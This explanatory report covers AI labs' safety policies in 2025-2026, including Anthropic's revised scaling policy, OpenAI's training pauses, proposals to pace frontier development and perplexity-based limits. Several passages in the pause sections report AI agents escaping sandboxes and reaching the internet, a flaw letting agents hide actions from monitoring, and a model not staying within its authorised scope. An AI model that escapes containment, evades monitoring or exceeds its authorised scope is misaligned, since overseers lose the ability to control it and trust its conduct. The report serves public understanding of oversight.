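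Two of the later changes came just as a requirement was about to take effect. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider working for a state. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted this was becoming harder to rule out. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

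This timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding its obligations. A company naturally looks hardest at a rule when it has to apply it, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 although the policy did not require one. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite shortly before it takes effect.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing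 ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any single company to implement. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. A lab also has a strong reason not to declare that a threshold has been crossed if it must then pause.

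Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepted some of the blame for the misunderstanding, writing in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A reader of the same post on another forum was not satisfied that there had always been escape clauses. The reader cited an earlier text on such policies, which described delaying AI "if needed" to get safeguards ready, and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

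Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think it gives up a useful signal, because a leading lab that stopped work would show governments that it believed its own warnings. Publishing a report that called the risk unacceptable and then carrying on would not have the same effect. They would have liked Anthropic to make more promises that did not depend on what its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

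Their first reaction to the revision was negative, but they came to see it more favourably. They had already thought Anthropic probably wouldn't pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which can cover models that only its staff use.

Anthropic's honesty about the pressure is welcome, but it weakens the case for having a careful lab at the frontier. Part of that case was that such a lab would behave differently when caution put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic now says that competition prevents it from promising to do so, which is roughly what its critics predicted. Pausing alone may also have some benefit. In Gan's race model, one lab that slows down a lot lowers the risk of catastrophe even though its two rivals keep racing. The model assumes that this lab keeps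 its influence over the others, but Anthropic has not published a calculation that shows the opposite result.

### The promise that remains

Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Under version 3.4, the promise applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

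Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold, so the promise may now depend mainly on whether any rival is close behind. OpenAI says it is automating research too. Anthropic can't see inside other labs and admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the clause applies.

Anthropic added safeguards when it could not tell whether its models would help a novice make a weapon, but it has no duty to delay when it can't tell whether a rival is close. A promise to delay unless it had clear evidence of a close rival would be much more demanding.

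The policy also requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger that rivals already create. Anthropic must also admit when it considers the overall risk high. It has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. Keeping that promise would help good practice spread but would not slow the race.

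An outside review is required when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic may not have reached that point because, as Zinner notes, its November decision rested on what it expected from future models. The company therefore gave an early warning without necessarily triggering the duties that apply to a particular model.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow

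OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if safeguards had reduced its risk to "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if the remaining risk was "high" or lower. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the two companies' early policies, includes a prediction that OpenAI would not follow the spirit of these rules if AGI seemed near.

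In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

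Google DeepMind attached fewer conditions in its 2025 framework. It argued that safeguards protect society only if everyone uses them, and said its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three to check because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind could do less than it recommends without announcing it. Anthropic has moved the strictest measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, so it can omit them without invoking an exception. In each case, one careless company could give the others a reason to do less. The frameworks therefore offer the least protection in the situation that most worries the labs' critics, a close race with at least one reckless competitor.

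### Graders and evaluators

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asks independent experts to grade AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers each got a D or slightly worse. None of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

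The ranking is more useful than the letter grades, which depend on how strict the experts are and how they weigh different kinds of work. The index also rewards disclosure, because the graders can't see inside the labs. A company that says little may get a worse grade than an equally dangerous one that publishes long reports. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the break-ins of 2026.

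Embedded evaluators could check things the index can't cover, because they could watch the labs make decisions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have given less access than they pledged in September 2026, and he blames expense and inconvenience as well as trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk reports are enough without embedded evaluators, since a company that wanted to mislead readers could meet the requirements while leaving out what mattered.

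METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve, though Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat that it began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them. METR publicly contradicted the company on whether it might already have crossed its research threshold, which a self-assessment could not have done. But Anthropic invited METR and controlled the redactions.

A good test of the September pledge would be whether evaluators can find out how a lab divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, which METR could not do. Another would be whether they can publish a warning the lab would prefer to keep private. Anthropic already makes a similar promise to formal reviewers of its risk reports, who may criticise the company publicly provided they don't reveal confidential information.

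### A voluntary accord and binding laws

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on superintelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. A company could set up everything in the accord without delaying any of its models. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. It does bring in xAI and Meta, which the December index had graded much lower than the leaders.

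Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, criticized Anthropic's reaction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a list of complaints in which Calvin says the company commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a lab in second place can still lead by example.

Some promises are now law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is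 higher. Williams and Freund say the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, which is the best evidence that Anthropic's example has had a lasting effect.

A law that makes a company follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Calvin calls this document weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it contains nothing binding on models used inside the company, where automated research would take place. California would presumably hold Anthropic to the Frontier Compliance Framework and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

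### When a promise costs something

The weapons safeguards are the best example of a written promise that changed what a lab did. Anthropic put them in place before anyone had proved they were necessary, and kept them when it weakened other parts of its policy in 2026. It says the cost to the business was reasonable. Pausing would have cost far more, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before it had to do so. OpenAI has never publicly acted on its promise to assist a rival, and doing so might have made it lose the race.

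Amodei answered Calvin with a list of expensive choices, including delaying the release of Mythos, strictly filtering biological material, refusing to sell to companies based in China, a dispute with the Department of War, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a fund for public benefit. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. Apart from the filtering, most were decisions Anthropic's leaders made at the time rather than requirements of its safety framework.

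They are evidence that Anthropic's present leaders will sometimes give up money for their principles, but weaker evidence of what the company will do under other leaders, or when it would have to give up its place at the frontier. This matters to rivals too, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a lab's restraint gives other labs room to be careful only if they believe it will last. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in under three years, which can't give them much confidence that it will.

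## Pauses, delays and proposed speed limits

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The frontier labs carried on. Amodei still thinks a pause then would have taught researchers little because the models were too weak, but he now wants to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work in 2026. The table lists the main cases.

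| Case | What stopped | How long | Reason given | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos | Release | February to June | Safety | Testing, including by METR | The release date, but not when the model was ready |
| OpenAI: first training pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs and some work on Astra | Only OpenAI's account |
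| Anthropic: training environments | Riskier environments, and hacking tests by outside firms | Several weeks for the environments | Break-ins during tests | Other training | Only Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI: second training pause | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model reached the internet | Attempts to break its own defences | Only OpenAI's account |
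| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Shelved in September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Work on other models | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic: next frontier model | Start of pre-training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security and alignment | Other research, and sales of existing models | A mention in its share prospectus |

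### OpenAI's two training pauses

The first pause affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards success. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and monitor more of its models' activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives another reason besides the attack on Hugging Face: early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August and did smaller runs in the meantime to see how the model behaved.

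OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". Some work on Astra already met the new security rules and went ahead. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. This was sensible, since a pause does the most good if safety research continues while capabilities research waits.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the new defences soon proved insufficient. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

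OpenAI ended that second pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sealed environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other organisations' systems.

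OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. In several of the race models, one lab's restraint lets the others be careful, but only while they know it is continuing. A rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed for three weeks after the restart that training was still paused.

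METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which kept the model from the public but did not stop development. By late November, OpenAI had a GPT-6.2 and an internal model with a better pre-training score, according to a graph that Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

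### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by a software developer, quotes an October post in which Amodei said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A delay like this costs a lab sales and keeps a dangerous tool from people outside the lab. It does less to slow the technology, because the lab's staff can still use the model to build the next one.

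In August, Anthropic stopped outside firms' hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It then postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model. The Associated Press reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WSOC-TV, that no particular incident prompted this decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

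In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company is using the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also plans to replace some outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write.

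The transfers are better evidence of changed priorities than the new date is, because an engineer who moves from pre-training to alignment is no longer making models more capable. The security work is harder to interpret, because Anthropic had a commercial reason to do much of it. It protects the company's trade secrets as well as protecting the public from anyone who might steal a dangerous model.

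Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### From a call to slow down to a draft of the rules

By June, Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that if it were possible to slow the technology effectively, "that would likely be a good thing". Anthropic had filed for its share sale only days earlier, and Scientific American found sceptics who saw the statement as business strategy. One, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

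That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei wanted the law to require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) adds that he thought tougher rules might become necessary later.

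By September he had concluded that better precautions were not enough and that AI itself had to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly with its own help, and the attack on Hugging Face made him fear what a more capable swarm of agents could do. He urged every frontier company to behave as if the attack had happened to it. His plan has three steps:

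1. Each lab gives embedded evaluators continuing access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, bearing in mind how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

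Dario Amodei argued that companies should begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation takes time. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

Amodei outlines a law based on five principles in the second part of the essay, published on 30 November. Lifland (2026) quotes and assesses the principles on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

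1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them and let them check its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit.** Labs would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
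5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under this plan the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. Promises that cover only release leave labs free to train a model and use it internally.

The speed limit is the most unusual of the five. Amodei points out that labs have used AI for years in unremarkable ways, such as writing code that filters training data. He thinks recursive self-improvement without any human involvement or understanding could become possible soon, and that no company should do it. To draw a line between these two extremes, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

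Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter version. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

### How much time a wait would gain

Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 90 days. Without a required wait, its researchers can use each model to work on the next one from the first day. With a 14-day wait, they must use the previous model for 14 of the 90 days. With a 90-day wait, they are always one generation behind. Research continues in every case, but more slowly when the AI doing part of it is older.

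Lifland has estimated the effects with a computer model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from wide ranges. Lifland's assumptions also favor a larger effect for the longer wait, because they have it begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

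Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training is much less effective. Lifland's model implies that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can keep finding better methods to use when pre-training begins.

Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but a lab can give up that much without changing the date of AGI significantly. The share of its lead that a lab loses is therefore a poor measure of how much the delay helps everyone else.

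The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day rule is almost worthless. After Amodei's first essay, he imagined a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changes the proposed speed from 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, so people would gain less than three months even if all capabilities research stopped during each wait.

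The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power labs may spend on AI research than make them prove each model is safe. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. But a limit on chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the chips they have. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, says such gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration.

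### OpenAI's proposed limits and the trouble with perplexity

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it became far cleverer than people. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want labs to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman admitted in a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

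The two men say OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs were working to similar standards. They therefore want a shared measure of capability and suggest using perplexity alongside other tests.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

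Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores on 22 November, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists several. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI could set off an avalanche of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027, and he wants labs to agree not to pass certain scores until they have better ways to monitor their models.

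A lab can estimate a model's perplexity score before training it, using scaling laws like those OpenAI published in 2020, so a limit on perplexity could stop a dangerous run before it began. But the lab cannot tell from the score which new abilities the model will have.

Mint's *Explained* reproduces four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges:

- Labs test their models on different text, so their scores are hard to compare.
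- Predicting text is not a task that anyone cares about for its own sake.
- The score misses improvements made after pre-training, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is unpredictable. Near that floor, a small improvement in the score could mean a big jump in ability.

The third difficulty is the most serious for a safety limit. The base model for GPT-5.2 scored about the same as the one for GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all the progress came from reasoning and from training done after the base model. A limit set just above GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

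Labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average score of 0.8, and another lab's splits it into 20 tokens with an average of 1.0. Both totals are 20, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better because its average is lower. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the total by the length of the text instead, which would solve this problem but not the others. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for one of its models, using OpenAI's test text and the same way of splitting it.

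Google DeepMind researchers also warn that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to publish its scores too, but he accepts that it may have a legal problem. Companies must limit what they say for some weeks after a share sale, until 14 December in Anthropic's case, and shareholders might sue over an important figure missing from the prospectus. If he is right, selling shares has made it harder for Anthropic to be open about how fast it is progressing.

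OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. Pachocki's proposal also does not say what milestone labs would have to reach before going past the limit, or who would verify that they had reached it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies, while Amodei wants a law. A law would bind labs that refused to join, but Congress would have to pass it. Company standards could start sooner, but any company could leave, and antitrust law may make some agreements risky.

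### Whether Anthropic's delay was real

The Tech Trenches article asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see pre-training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because the company decides which work is exempt as safety research, and the history of RLHF shows how hard it is to separate safety research from other work.

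Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors before 30 November. In the prospectus for its share sale, dated 26 October, it said it had "recently" postponed pre-training a new model "for more than a month". The critic complains that the company presented the same fact as a business risk before the sale and as leadership on safety afterwards. But the earlier disclosure also supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Even this critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The disclosure also shows that the company made the decision at least a month before it could use it to promote the essay.

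In its prospectus, Anthropic also told investors that its call to pace frontier AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz notes. Lawyers may have added this to avoid a commitment that shareholders could enforce, but it still gave investors formal notice not to treat the call as a plan for the company.

Anthropic also kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, since he said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But customers and rivals would therefore see little difference between a company that was pacing itself and one that was not.

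Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV. Funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay, but it gives no sign that they expected it to cost the company much.

### What rivals and governments did

Google did not announce a similar delay. By Freedom Bunker's count, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The site is hostile and not very reliable, and even an accurate count would not show that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down, since companies prepare releases months ahead. Similarly, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, but before OpenAI had told the public about it. Changes to rivals' training plans after they learn of a delay would be better evidence of how they respond, but companies do not publish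 those plans.

Slowing down might also help China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. He wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing model theft, and stopping rivals from training models on American models' answers without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz supports three chip bills that Amodei favours and thinks China is further behind than Amodei does.

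If Lifland is right, these measures are not enough. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so a slowdown long enough to help would need China's agreement. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begun a dialogue, but neither limits the speed of AI development. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes".

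Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects to Amodei's law because it would give too much power to officials and large companies. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the regulators who could shut it down. He also expects the companies that can afford the most lawyers to write the rules and keep others out.

Amodei proposes a defined procedure for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland expects contested decisions anyway, but he thinks government control would be better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. The waiting period would affect only labs with a significantly more capable model, not start-ups far behind them, so the objection about cost applies more to audits and paperwork.

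Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws. Mowshowitz says recent proposals to override state laws at least offer federal rules in return, unlike the 2025 attempt. He would accept an override only on the specific matters the federal law covers.

### Why Amodei rejects a full halt

Amodei wants a slower race, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

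The first reason is an argument against a halt by one company or country, but not against a halt that included China. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. If he would still refuse, his case rests on the other two reasons. The benefits are a reason to want AI eventually, but they count against a short pause only to the extent that people suffer or die waiting for them. Most of Amodei's critics disagree with him about the third reason, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how he would find out in time if he were wrong.

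Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. The United States would therefore give up some of its lead without knowing whether China would agree. Amodei's plan would instead let frontier labs keep building more capable models while governments tried to agree on how fast they should go.
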